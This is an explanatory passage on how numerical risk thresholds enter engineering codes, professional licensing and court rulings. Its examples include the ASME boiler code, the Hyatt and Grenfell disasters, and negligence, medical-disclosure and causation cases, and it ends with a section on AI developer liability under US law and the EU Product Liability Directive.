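For a shut-off that acts only on demand, a company could test whether the software meets any of the levels if it could simulate realistic demands quickly. For software that runs continuously, testing even hundreds of units isn't enough to show that it meets the higher levels. The standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. It also recommends techniques for writing and checking software at each level, and companies often rely on these.

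The evidence that these techniques deliver the stated failure rates is weak. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices help, and called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what a company could claim after following those practices. Nobody was collecting figures on how often properties that engineers had mathematically "proved" turned out to be false.

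A company would also need a long time to build a convincing record of past successes. If a method has worked all n times it was used, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next system misses its target, and confirming each success could take years of service.

Development rules can prevent many mistakes, and dropping them just because nobody has measured their effect would be reckless. But they mostly require checks that software does what its designers specified. MCAS on the 737 MAX broadly did what Boeing had specified, and the specification was dangerous. Ashmore adds that where engineers can measure reliability, a company that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk, which matters if the law requires it to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

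Some respected practitioners would stop using failure rates for software and demand better methods instead. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a method is better only if it makes accidents rarer, so its supporters still need to argue about probabilities.

### Evidence after release

Once a product is in service, its use generates far more evidence than any test could. A fleet of 1,000 airliners flies about 3 million hours a year, so one year without a particular type of failure supports the claim that it happens at most once per million hours, and ten years support a limit of once per 10 million. That limit is still 100 times higher than aviation's target, and passengers bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a regulator could openly set a looser requirement for a system's early years. This would be a political decision about acceptable risk, and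 more honest than claiming a reliability that nobody has shown.

A service record also applies only to the version of the system that produced it. American telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until 15 January 1990, when AT&T's long-distance network failed for about nine hours. The cause was a mistake in a software update that AT&T had installed the month before.

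## How do thresholds enter codes and professional duties?

A manufacturer has to meet a technical limit only if a law, contract or professional duty requires it. Legislators seldom write these limits themselves. In the United States, committees at private engineering societies write many of them, and governments then make them compulsory. The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is one of the oldest examples.

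### The boiler code

ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports that more than 2,000 American boilers exploded in the 1880s, the society's first decade. About 100,000 boilers were in use by 1890, so there was on average at least one explosion a year for every 500 boilers. Owners were also raising the pressure to get more work from their engines, and a typical rating rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890.

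In 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. An insurer's account reprinted in *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010) gives the date as 20 March. Massachusetts soon passed its own boiler rules, and manufacturers faced the prospect of different rules in every state. In 1911 ASME set up a committee to write a single code. Some manufacturers and railways opposed the code, but the first edition, 114 small pages long, came out in 1915.

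More than 800 volunteers now maintain the code. ASME's *Rules for Construction of Pressure Vessels* (2015) describes the committee as balanced among the interests concerned. The committee publishes proposed changes for comment and must consider objections.

Governments make the code binding through incorporation by reference, in which the law names the document instead of copying it out. According to ASME, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have adopted parts of the code. A federal agency, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, must name a particular edition, so a later edition becomes binding only when the agency changes its regulation.

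Certification and inspection make the adopted code hard for manufacturers to ignore. ASME's *Rules for Construction of Power Boilers* (2023) reserves the society's mark for certified firms whose products meet every applicable requirement. An inspector employed by a state or an insurer checks each boiler during manufacture, watches its pressure test and signs its papers. In most states, inspectors also examine boilers in service.

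ASME says equipment built to the code has an outstanding safety record, but its history gives no explosion figures from before and after adoption. Explosions like Brockton's did become very rare. Over the same period, though, steel replaced iron, electric motors replaced factory steam engines, and insurers inspected more boilers. The code probably deserves much of the credit, but comparing states that adopted it early with states that adopted it late would provide better evidence than the long-term decline.

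### Lowering the safety factor

A key number in the code is the design factor, the stress that breaks the steel divided by the highest stress the code allows in use. ASME has cut it several times. The table shows the effect on a tank 2 metres across that holds 20 times atmospheric pressure and is made of a common steel that breaks at 485 megapascals.

| Date | Equipment | Factor | Wall needed |
|---|---|---|---|
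| 1914 edition | Boilers | 5 | 20.6 mm |
| Second World War | Pressure vessels, under extra conditions | 4 | 16.5 mm |
| 1968 | Vessels designed by detailed stress analysis | 3 | 12.4 mm |
| 1999 | Ordinary vessels | 3.5 | 14.4 mm |
| 2007 | Vessels designed by detailed stress analysis | 2.4 | 11.5 mm |

The design factor alone would allow the last wall to be only 9.9 mm thick. But the code also keeps the stress below two-thirds of the 260 megapascals at which this steel starts to stretch permanently, and that limit now sets the thickness.

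The wartime cut in the safety factor was mainly meant to save steel. The committee had some evidence that the lower factor was safe, because in the 1930s it had allowed a factor of 4 for certain boilers if inspectors examined them every year. ASME made the cut permanent after the war.

The cut to 3 depended on better calculations. Until about 1964 the codes relied on "design by formula", according to an article published by the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. Engineers calculated the wall thickness but not the higher stresses around openings and corners, which the large factor covered. Under the newer method, they calculate those stresses too (criteria in ASME, 1969). This removed some of the uncertainty that the factor had covered, and the rules for materials and weld inspection were also stricter.

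By 1999 the committee could cite decades of improvement in steel, welding and inspection, as well as European codes that already allowed thinner walls. Those codes also put commercial pressure on ASME, since a thicker vessel costs more. In the same year, ASME reduced the standard water-pressure test from 1.5 times the design pressure to 1.3 times. The test still loads the steel to about 37% of its breaking strength (1.5/4 before, 1.3/3.5 now), but the test pressure is now closer to the pressure the vessel works at.

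A good record at a safety factor of 4 doesn't show that 3.5 is enough. The wartime cut to 4 had better evidence, because some boilers had already run at that factor. But those boilers were inspected yearly, so strictly their record supported a factor of 4 only with yearly inspections. Anyone who relaxes a limit because of such a record should keep the conditions that produced it.

### What a licence adds

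A code can't anticipate every design, so American states also regulate the people who apply it. An engineer normally needs an accredited degree, about four years of experience and passes in two examinations to get a licence. Licensed engineers sign and seal their drawings, which makes them personally responsible for the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers tells its members to "hold paramount" the safety of the public, which puts it above the wishes of a client. A state board can take away a licence even if nobody sues or prosecutes. (Most American engineers have no licence, largely because states exempt those who work for manufacturers.)

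These safeguards failed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where two walkways fell into the crowded atrium during a dance on 17 July 1981. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) counted 113 deaths, while SGH, an engineering firm that investigated for the construction manager's insurer, gives 114.

One walkway hung directly below the other. In the original drawings, long steel rods ran from the roof through the beams of the upper walkway and down to the lower one, so each walkway put its weight on the rods. During construction, the steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones. The lower walkway then hung from the beams of the upper one, so the connections between those beams and the roof rods had to carry both walkways.

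| Load on each upper connection | As first drawn | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Load to design for | 9.2 tonnes | 18.5 tonnes |
| Strength expected under the building code | 15.4 tonnes | 30.8 tonnes |
| Estimated actual strength | 9.3 tonnes | 8.4 tonnes |
| Actual strength as a share of expected | 60% | 27% |

The Bureau estimated that at most 63 people were on the two walkways. The most heavily loaded connection was carrying about 9.7 tonnes, of which 8.6 tonnes was the weight of the walkways. From the day they were built, the walkways could barely support their own weight. The original design also broke the building code, but the Bureau concluded it would have held that evening's crowd.

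BTW Media lists unclear delegation among the causes. The engineers expected the fabricator to design the connection, and the fabricator thought the engineers already had. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the fabricator's drawings as reviewed, but nobody had calculated whether the connection was strong enough. The engineers missed another chance to catch the problem when they undertook to check the steel connections after part of the atrium roof fell during construction in 1979.

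Prosecutors brought no criminal charges. In 1986 the Missouri licensing board revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, after a judge found them grossly negligent. Gillum argued that he had relied on others, but an appeal court ruled in 1988 that his seal made him responsible. This rule gives engineers a strong reason to check what they sign, but it can't ensure that they do, and here the penalty came more than four years after the collapse.

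### Grenfell Tower

English building law states many duties in general terms. For example, a building's outer walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire", and official guidance, Approved Document B, describes ways to achieve this. Like the FDA's guidance, it is voluntary, but most builders follow it.

On 14 June 2017, a fire spread up the new cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found failures at every stage between the guidance and the finished wall.

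The guidance allowed materials rated Class 0 on the outer surface of a tall building. Laboratories gave this rating after small tests of how quickly flames spread across a material's surface and how much heat it gave off. Grenfell's panels had a core of polyethylene, a highly flammable plastic, between two thin sheets of aluminium. The metal could protect the plastic in a small test but not in a large fire, so a Class 0 rating didn't show that a panel was safe on a building. In 2001 a panel of this kind burned violently in a large test commissioned by the government, which neither published the result nor tightened the guidance.

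The inquiry also found "systematic dishonesty" among manufacturers. Arconic, which made the panels, knew that they burned much more fiercely when folded into boxes, called cassettes, than when riveted on flat. It withheld the worst results from the British Board of Agrément, a private certifier, whose certificate treated the two forms alike and so would have misled even a careful buyer. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, added fire-resistant boards to a test wall in 2014 and then marketed the product without mentioning them. Another insulation maker, Kingspan, relied for years on a 2005 test of a product that it had since changed.

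The inquiry criticised the certifiers for failing to challenge manufacturers, who were also their customers. It also found that the refurbishment's architect, main contractor and cladding contractor each thought someone else was responsible for checking the cladding against the fire rules. The fire consultants never completed their safety strategy, and the local council's building inspectors approved the work anyway. As in Kansas City, several organisations reviewed the design, but none of them had established that it was safe.

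### The duties created since the fire

In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall. The Building Safety Act 2022 then created a Building Safety Regulator and stricter rules for "higher-risk" buildings, mainly blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The regulator must approve the design before construction starts and the finished building before residents move in. Clients, lead designers and lead contractors now have legal duties to make sure the work complies. Once people live there, a named "accountable person" must assess the risks of fire and structural failure and take all reasonable steps to control them. The government removed Class 0 from the guidance in 2025.

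The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists 30 of the inquiry's 61 outstanding recommendations as complete and expects to finish the rest by the end of 2029. Repairs are also slow. By the end of July 2026, owners had finished work on 1,833 of the 4,697 buildings with unsafe cladding that the government was monitoring, or about a quarter to a third of the total it eventually expects. Law360's *UK Introduces Legislation To Speed Unsafe Cladding Repairs* describes an October 2026 bill that would create criminal penalties for obstructing repairs.

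The inquiry wanted a single construction regulator that would also test and certify products. The UK government accepts the single regulator but says that certifying products would give the regulator a new conflict of interest, so it plans to license and supervise private certifiers instead. A regulator might be reluctant to admit that its own certificate was wrong, but so might a private certifier, which also depends on manufacturers for its income. The government's approach will therefore work only if the supervision is much tougher than before.

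Developers have mostly complained about delay. In 2025, approvals before construction often took far longer than the 12-week target. Construction Enquirer's *BSR turns the tide as approvals outpace new home applications* (2026) reported in June that the regulator had decided on schemes covering nearly 15,000 homes in 12 weeks and was clearing applications faster than new ones arrived. In December, the housing ministry's *Government launches review of building safety system* (MHCLG, 2026) announced an independent review of the whole regime, including the approval stages and the definition of a higher-risk building. The review is due to report in September 2027.

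### Objections to this way of making rules

Critics object that companies influence the committees that regulate them, as happened with the boiler code. By 1943 ASME was inviting local authorities to send its committee questions about the code's meaning. In 1971 an executive of a company that made boiler safety devices, who was also vice-chairman of the relevant subcommittee, helped draft such a question about a type of device sold by a competitor, Hydrolevel. The subcommittee's chairman wrote a reply that cast doubt on the device, and the company's salesmen used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held ASME liable under competition law.

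Defenders reply that manufacturers know the most about their products, and that American accreditation rules generally stop any single interest from holding more than a third of the seats on a safety committee. The cap limits manufacturers' votes, but it doesn't give consumers as much time or expertise. Leaving the work to government isn't obviously better, since Class 0 was in the government's own guidance. The inquiry recommended putting more academics on the bodies that advise on that guidance, and the government says it has done so.

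Another complaint is that people must pay to read rules that bind them. A full set of the boiler code costs many thousands of dollars. Standards organisations say sales fund their work, and many let people read adopted standards online but not download them. In 2023 a US appeals court ruled that a non-profit group could post standards that had become law, and found little evidence that this had hurt sales. Standards organisations do need the money, but that is a weak reason to charge people to read the law.

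Codes can also lag behind what engineers know. ASME issues a new edition every two years and, between editions, approves "code cases" that permit new materials and methods. ASME's *Code Cases* (2019) collects those approved over about four months. Official guidance can take much longer to change. A coroner asked for a review of Approved Document B in 2013, after an earlier fatal fire in London, and the government had not completed one when Grenfell burned. Recommendations from the current review are due by March 2027. Caution makes sense when a committee wants to relax a limit, as ASME did with its design factor, but a test like the one in 2001 should lead to a warning within weeks.

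The hardest objection to answer is that people stop thinking once they have a rule to follow. The inquiry recommended that every section of the fire guidance warn readers that following it may not satisfy the law. It also advised against including acceptable figures for fire spread and evacuation time, because buildings differ and a qualified fire engineer should calculate them for each one. The government accepted both recommendations. But anyone in Britain can still call themselves a fire engineer. The government is only now setting up a regulated profession and offering universities £13 million to train more fire engineers.

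The connection that failed in the Hyatt walkways was not among the standard details in the steel designers' manual, so its safety already depended on an engineer calculating its strength. More room for judgement would not have prevented the collapse. Professional judgement can replace a fixed number only if a named person has to make the calculation and someone else checks it.

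## What do courts make of risk thresholds?

Courts usually become involved after somebody has been hurt, whereas codes and licences set out beforehand what people should do. To win a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Lawyers call the conduct the law requires the "standard of care", and it is rarely expressed as a number.

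### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to express reasonable care as a formula came from a lawsuit over the loss of a barge in New York harbour. In January 1944 the attendant of the *Anna C* left it moored at a pier and went ashore. About 21 hours later, after men from a tug had adjusted its lines, the barge broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

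Judge Learned Hand wrote the opinion in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York. He said that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

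The court put no figures into the formula. Suppose an attendant costs $30 a day, and the barge and its cargo are worth $50,000. If an unattended barge in a crowded harbour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sinking each day, the expected daily loss is $50 and the owner should pay for the attendant. In a quiet harbour where the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $5 and the owner does not have to. Strictly, P should include only the accidents that the precaution would prevent. If an attendant could save the barge only half the time, the benefit in the crowded harbour would drop to $25, less than the attendant's $30 cost.

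The formula sets no tolerable level of risk. Removing a one in a million chance of a $100 million accident is worth $100, so a company that leaves out a $10 part that would prevent the accident is negligent, however small the risk. A much larger risk can be lawful if every precaution would cost more than the expected harm it prevents. The formula also gives costs and benefits equal weight, whereas British employers must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

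Hand himself doubted that anyone could do the calculation, writing in a 1949 case that statistics on the probability of injury were never available. His ruling for the Second Circuit in the barge case held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had a good excuse for being away, and left the owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. American judges usually tell juries to consider what a reasonable person would have done, without mentioning the formula.

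### When a whole industry is too slow

Fifteen years earlier, Hand had considered whether a company can defend itself by pointing to what its competitors do. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Radio stations had broadcast forecasts of worsening weather, and four other tows had taken shelter. The two tugs had only their masters' own radio sets, which did not work.

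The Second Circuit's *The TJ Hooper* (1932) held the tugs' owner liable. A reliable radio cost little, and one of the masters said he would have sought shelter if he had heard the evening forecast. The owner's best argument was that most companies did not yet supply radios. Hand replied that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

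The Second Circuit found "no custom at all" about radios, since one company supplied them and the rest left the matter to their crews. The court therefore didn't overrule the custom of an industry, though lawyers often cite the case as an example of that. Strictly, it ruled only that once some companies have found a cheap device necessary, the others can't excuse themselves by saying that it isn't yet universal. Hand also accepted that common practice is reasonable in most cases, so a company that follows an industry standard still has good evidence on its side.

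### What doctors must do, and what they must say

English courts give doctors more protection than Hand gave the tugs' owner. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy because the hospital had not given him a drug to relax his muscles. Doctors disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors reject it.

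In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a doctor supported by expert opinion can still be liable if the judge is not satisfied that the opinion is "reasonable or responsible" (quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*). Judges rarely reject expert opinion in this way, because they would have to find that it has no logical basis.

The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned a different kind of decision, what to tell a patient. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. When that happened, the baby had about a 0.2% chance of nerve damage to an arm and a less than 0.1% chance of cerebral palsy or death from lack of oxygen. Montgomery's doctor did not mention these risks. The doctor thought the risk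 of serious injury was very small and that most women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean section, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm.

The outcome depended partly on which risk the courts considered. Based on the combined figures, the chance of cerebral palsy or death was below 1 in 10,000 births to diabetic mothers. The Scottish courts concentrated on the small risk of grave injury and rejected the claim. The UK Supreme Court focused on the 9–10% risk of an obstetric emergency, which was also frightening and dangerous for the mother. It ruled that the doctor should have disclosed that risk.

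Doctors must now take reasonable care to tell patients about any "material" risk of a recommended treatment. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The court said that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages", because it also depends on what the harm would mean for the patient and what the alternatives are. In the Australian case *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), for example, a woman was almost blind in one eye, and her surgeon did not warn her of a roughly 1 in 14,000 risk to the other. She lost her sight, and the court held that he should have told her.

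Before this, some judges had started to treat a percentage as a rule. In 1985 a judge in *Sidaway*, then the leading case, gave a 10% risk of a stroke as an example of something a doctor must disclose. The UK Supreme Court observed that some later judges had focused on the example and lost sight of the principle behind it.

Montgomery's doctor also had a numerical threshold. She would have offered a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kg. She estimated 3.9 kg, and he weighed 4.25 kg at birth. Her estimate was for a date five days before the planned birth, and she ignored the ultrasound's 10% margin of error because allowing for it would have meant operating on nearly all diabetic mothers. With that margin, the estimate covered anything from about 3.5 to 4.3 kg, so it could hardly show whether the baby was above or below the threshold.

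*Montgomery* was a Scottish case, but the same principles apply in England. The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) limited what doctors must tell patients about alternative treatments. Neil McCulloch, aged 39, died after a cardiologist decided not to offer him anti-inflammatory drugs for a suspected heart condition, and experts disagreed about whether she should have. The court held that the *Bolam* test determines which alternatives are reasonable. If ten treatments are possible but a doctor, supported by responsible professional opinion, considers only four reasonable, the doctor need not tell the patient about the other six.

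Under the court's compromise, the medical profession determines which treatments are options, and the patient weighs their risks. The family's lawyers argued that this undermines the patient's right to choose, and they had a point, since patients can't weigh options they have never heard of. But the rule the lawyers proposed could have required doctors to present treatments they thought clinically wrong.

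### Breaking a rule and following one

In many American states, breaking a safety law is negligence in itself if the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of victim. New York's highest court applied this rule in *Martin v. Herzog* (1920) to a man who had driven a buggy at night without the lights the law required. The other side must still prove that the breach contributed to the accident. In Britain, by contrast, injured workers since 2013 have generally had to prove negligence, not just that their employer broke a health and safety regulation.

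Breaking a safety rule hurts a company in court more than following it helps. In most cases, compliance is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence. This makes sense if the rule is only a minimum. A driver who keeps to the speed limit on an icy road can still be going too fast, and a manufacturer may know about a danger that the regulator doesn't, as some of the companies behind Grenfell's cladding did. The drawback is that a company can do everything a regulator asks and still not know whether a jury will think it was enough.

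### When federal approval blocks a claim

Congress has removed this uncertainty for some products by letting federal approval override, or "preempt", state law, the basis for most American injury claims. In two cases a year apart, the Supreme Court reached opposite results on approvals by the same agency.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding review, which took about 1,200 hours per device on average. Federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that an award of damages would amount to such a requirement, so the patient's claim failed.

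*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned a musician who lost part of her arm to gangrene after an anti-nausea drug injected into a vein reached an artery. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but did not forbid the method of injection. The law on prescription drugs has no clause like the one for devices, and FDA rules let a company strengthen a warning without waiting for approval. The Court ruled 6–3 that her claim against the manufacturer could go ahead. It would have failed only with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning.

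The results differed because the statutes were worded differently and the companies weren't equally free to change their labels, and had little to do with how well the FDA had assessed each product. Devices that reach the market by the FDA's quicker route, which mostly checks that they resemble existing ones, generally don't get the protection that Medtronic got.

The Court extended the *Riegel* approach in June 2026 with its 7–2 decision in *Monsanto v. Durnell*. The decision bars claims that a weedkiller should have carried a cancer warning if the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved its label without one (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says the Court treated the agency's decision as a federal labelling requirement that state lawsuits cannot alter. Another firm, Dechert, says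 the reasoning applies to products regulated under similar statutes, including over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods.

The majority in *Riegel* argued that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, while a regulator can weigh both. The majority in *Wyeth* replied, in effect, that companies know more about their drugs than the FDA does, especially after release, and that lawsuits reveal hidden dangers. Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on how well the regulator monitors a product after approving it. Since *Durnell*, the EPA has more reason to revisit old decisions promptly, because injured users can no longer pressure a company by suing over a missing warning.

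### More likely than not

In a civil case, the claimant normally has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not, a probability above 50%. The treatment formula from medicine gives the same figure if wrongly making a defendant pay is as bad as wrongly rejecting a claim. In a criminal trial, convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. If it is ten times worse, the formula gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%.

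The 95% confidence level used in science can't be compared directly with the 50% threshold used in civil courts, because the first describes a procedure and the second is the probability that one particular claim is true. Suppose a study estimates that a chemical triples the risk of a disease, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 10 times. The result is not statistically significant, because the interval includes 1. But if nothing else were known, there would be about a 75% chance that the chemical at least doubles the risk, so a court that ignored the study would be discarding useful evidence.

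Doubling matters because of a common argument about individual cases. Suppose 10 in 10,000 people normally get a disease, and 25 in 10,000 get it after exposure to a chemical. The relative risk is 2.5, and 15 of the 25 cases would not otherwise have happened. If nothing distinguishes the 25 patients, each has a 60% chance of being one of the 15. In general, with a relative risk of RR,

Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

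The probability that an exposure caused a person's injury passes 50% when the relative risk passes 2. A federal appeals court used this argument in 1995 to reject claims that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects, because no expert could say that it more than doubled the risk.

Applied strictly, the rule makes compensation jump at the threshold. The table assumes a normal rate of 10 cases per 10,000 people.

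| Relative risk | Cases among 10,000 exposed people | Extra cases | Probability of causation | Cases the company pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 5 | 33% | 0 |
| 1.9 | 19 | 9 | 47% | 0 |
| 2.1 | 21 | 11 | 52% | 21 |
| 3.0 | 30 | 20 | 67% | 30 |

A company whose product raises the risk by 90% pays nothing for the harm it causes, while one whose product raises it by 110% pays for almost twice as many cases as it caused. Courts could remove this jump by making each company pay every patient in proportion to the probability that its product caused the harm, but they seldom do.

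The formula can also give the wrong probability if the study is biased, or if the patient had a much larger dose than the people studied or has another likely cause, such as heavy smoking. And it misses cases in which exposure only makes a disease start earlier. Suppose 100 people would all have become ill at 70, but exposure makes them ill at 65. A study that counts cases up to the age of 75 finds the same number with and without exposure, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, even though exposure took five healthy years from each person.

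In mesothelioma cases, British judges have imposed liability far below the threshold. Mesothelioma is a cancer caused mainly by asbestos, and scientists can't tell which exposure caused a particular case. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), a factory had raised an office worker's risk by only 18% over the risk from asbestos in the general environment. The formula gives a 15% probability that the factory caused her illness, but the court held it liable in full under a special rule for this disease. Without that rule, almost no one exposed to asbestos in several places could prove a claim. The rule also makes some employers pay for illnesses they probably didn't cause.

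### Statistical significance is not a bright line

The US Supreme Court considered statistical significance in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy containing zinc that users applied inside the nose. Doctors had told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell, but it did not tell investors. When a television programme reported the problem in 2004, the share price fell by about a quarter. Investors sued, and Matrixx argued that the doctors' reports could not have mattered to them because there were too few to be statistically significant.

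The Court unanimously rejected this argument. It said doctors and the FDA act on evidence that falls short of significance, so a reasonable investor might too. It also said that a company need not disclose every report of a side effect, because some users of any popular drug will fall ill by coincidence. The source, number and seriousness of the reports all matter. In 2009 the FDA warned people to stop using the nasal products, after more than 130 reports.

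In *Matrixx*, the court considered whether investors would have wanted to know about reports that Zicam had damaged people's sense of smell, much as the court in *Montgomery* considered what a patient would want to know. The *Matrixx* court did not decide whether Zicam had caused the damage. A person can reasonably want to hear about a danger long before anyone has proved it, so a significance level is a poor test of what to disclose. Proving that a product caused an injury takes stronger evidence, and American judges can still exclude expert testimony that rests on weak studies.

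### The benzene case

Courts also limit how small a risk a regulator may act on. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), America's workplace safety regulator, cut the limit for benzene in factory air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA assumed that no level of a cancer-causing chemical was safe, so it set the limit as low as industry could manage.

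The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, said that a "safe" workplace need not be free of risk. Before tightening a limit, OSHA had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk under the existing one. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer, he wrote, the risk clearly would not be significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour carried a one in a thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant.

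The two examples are a million times apart, and Stevens left it to OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. He added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket", and that OSHA could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. OSHA adopted a benchmark of one in a thousand over a 45-year working life. That is about 1 in 45,000 a year, much lower than the 1 in 1,000 a year that HSE treats as the limit for British workers. But OSHA may start to regulate at its threshold, whereas work must normally stop above HSE's.

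OSHA did the calculation and issued the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987. It estimated that a working life at the old limit would cause 95 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 10 at the new one. OSHA did not think industry could go lower, so even the new limit left a risk ten times the Court's example of a significant one.

In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that the ruling made workers bear the uncertainty while scientists gathered evidence. The nine-year delay supports his objection, since the calculation led to the same limit. But if regulators didn't have to show that a risk is large enough to matter, they could spend heavily on negligible risks and neglect serious ones. A year later, in a case about cotton dust, the Court ruled that OSHA need not also weigh costs against benefits, as Hand's test would require, when it sets such limits.

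### AI developers

An AI developer that causes harm can face the same kind of negligence claim as a tug owner. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that this already gives voluntary AI standards legal weight in the United States. The paper cites the tugboat case to show that judges look for reasonable practice, not just common practice, and suggests that a court could use NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework as a guide to what is reasonable.

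Courts could use developers' published safety frameworks in a similar way. If most leading developers promise to run a certain test before release, a company that skips it will have trouble arguing that the test is unreasonable. A claimant could also use a company's failure to keep its own promise as evidence. But American courts often decline to treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard, partly because doing so would punish companies for promising more than the law requires. And under *The T.J. Hooper*, a developer could follow its framework fully and still be negligent if the whole industry's frameworks were too weak.

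Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. Suppose a model raises a criminal's chance of carrying out an attack from 10% to 15%. Only a third of the attacks that succeed with its help would otherwise have failed, so a victim relying on that figure alone could not show that the attack would probably have failed without the model. Kierans and colleagues argue that AI companies should be liable for misuse, just as nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators failed to take adequate security measures.

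They also argue that thorough documentation reduces a careful developer's liability. They rely mainly on nuclear security research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records of how a company manages risk can limit its exposure and make insurance easier to get. This is expert opinion about another industry, and it doesn't show how juries treat such records. In a 1981 case about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when it was hit from behind, a California court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, partly because Ford had weighed the cost of cheap repairs against injuries and deaths. The economist Kip Viscusi later found that mock jurors tended to punish companies more if they had done a cost-benefit analysis. Records probably help a developer that dealt with the dangers it found, but hurt one that released the model anyway.

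Liability also gives weak incentives to prevent the largest disasters. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and could halve that chance for $10 million a year. The precaution would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, so Hand's formula requires it. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, the precaution saves it only $1 million a year in expected damages. A legal cap on damages has the same effect. Kierans and colleagues see a model in America's cap for nuclear operators, combined with federal certification, though they acknowledge that a cap does not limit the harm itself. This arrangement would be safe only if the certifier required the precautions that the company no longer had a financial reason to take.

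The European Union, by contrast, explicitly covers software, including AI, in its new Product Liability Directive, although it abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025. Member states must apply the new directive to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the directive gives no number for that level of safety.

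Under the directive, as in American negligence law, breaking a safety rule counts more against a defendant than following one counts in its favour. If a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question, the court presumes it is defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The court must also consider compliance, but compliance is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. In most countries, makers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

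Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Makers remain responsible for later updates and for failing to provide security updates that were within their control. The rules cover death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses, so someone who loses savings to a chatbot's bad advice would need another legal basis for a claim.

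## What thresholds apply to AI that drives or diagnoses?

The FDA has accepted numerical goals for individual medical products, and regulators mostly use a human driver as the benchmark for self-driving cars. A numerical safety threshold is easiest to set for AI with a single job, such as reading eye scans or driving a car, because people can agree on what counts as a failure and then count failures. Neither negligence law nor the EU's liability directive sets a number for how safe an AI product must be.

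### Screening for eye disease

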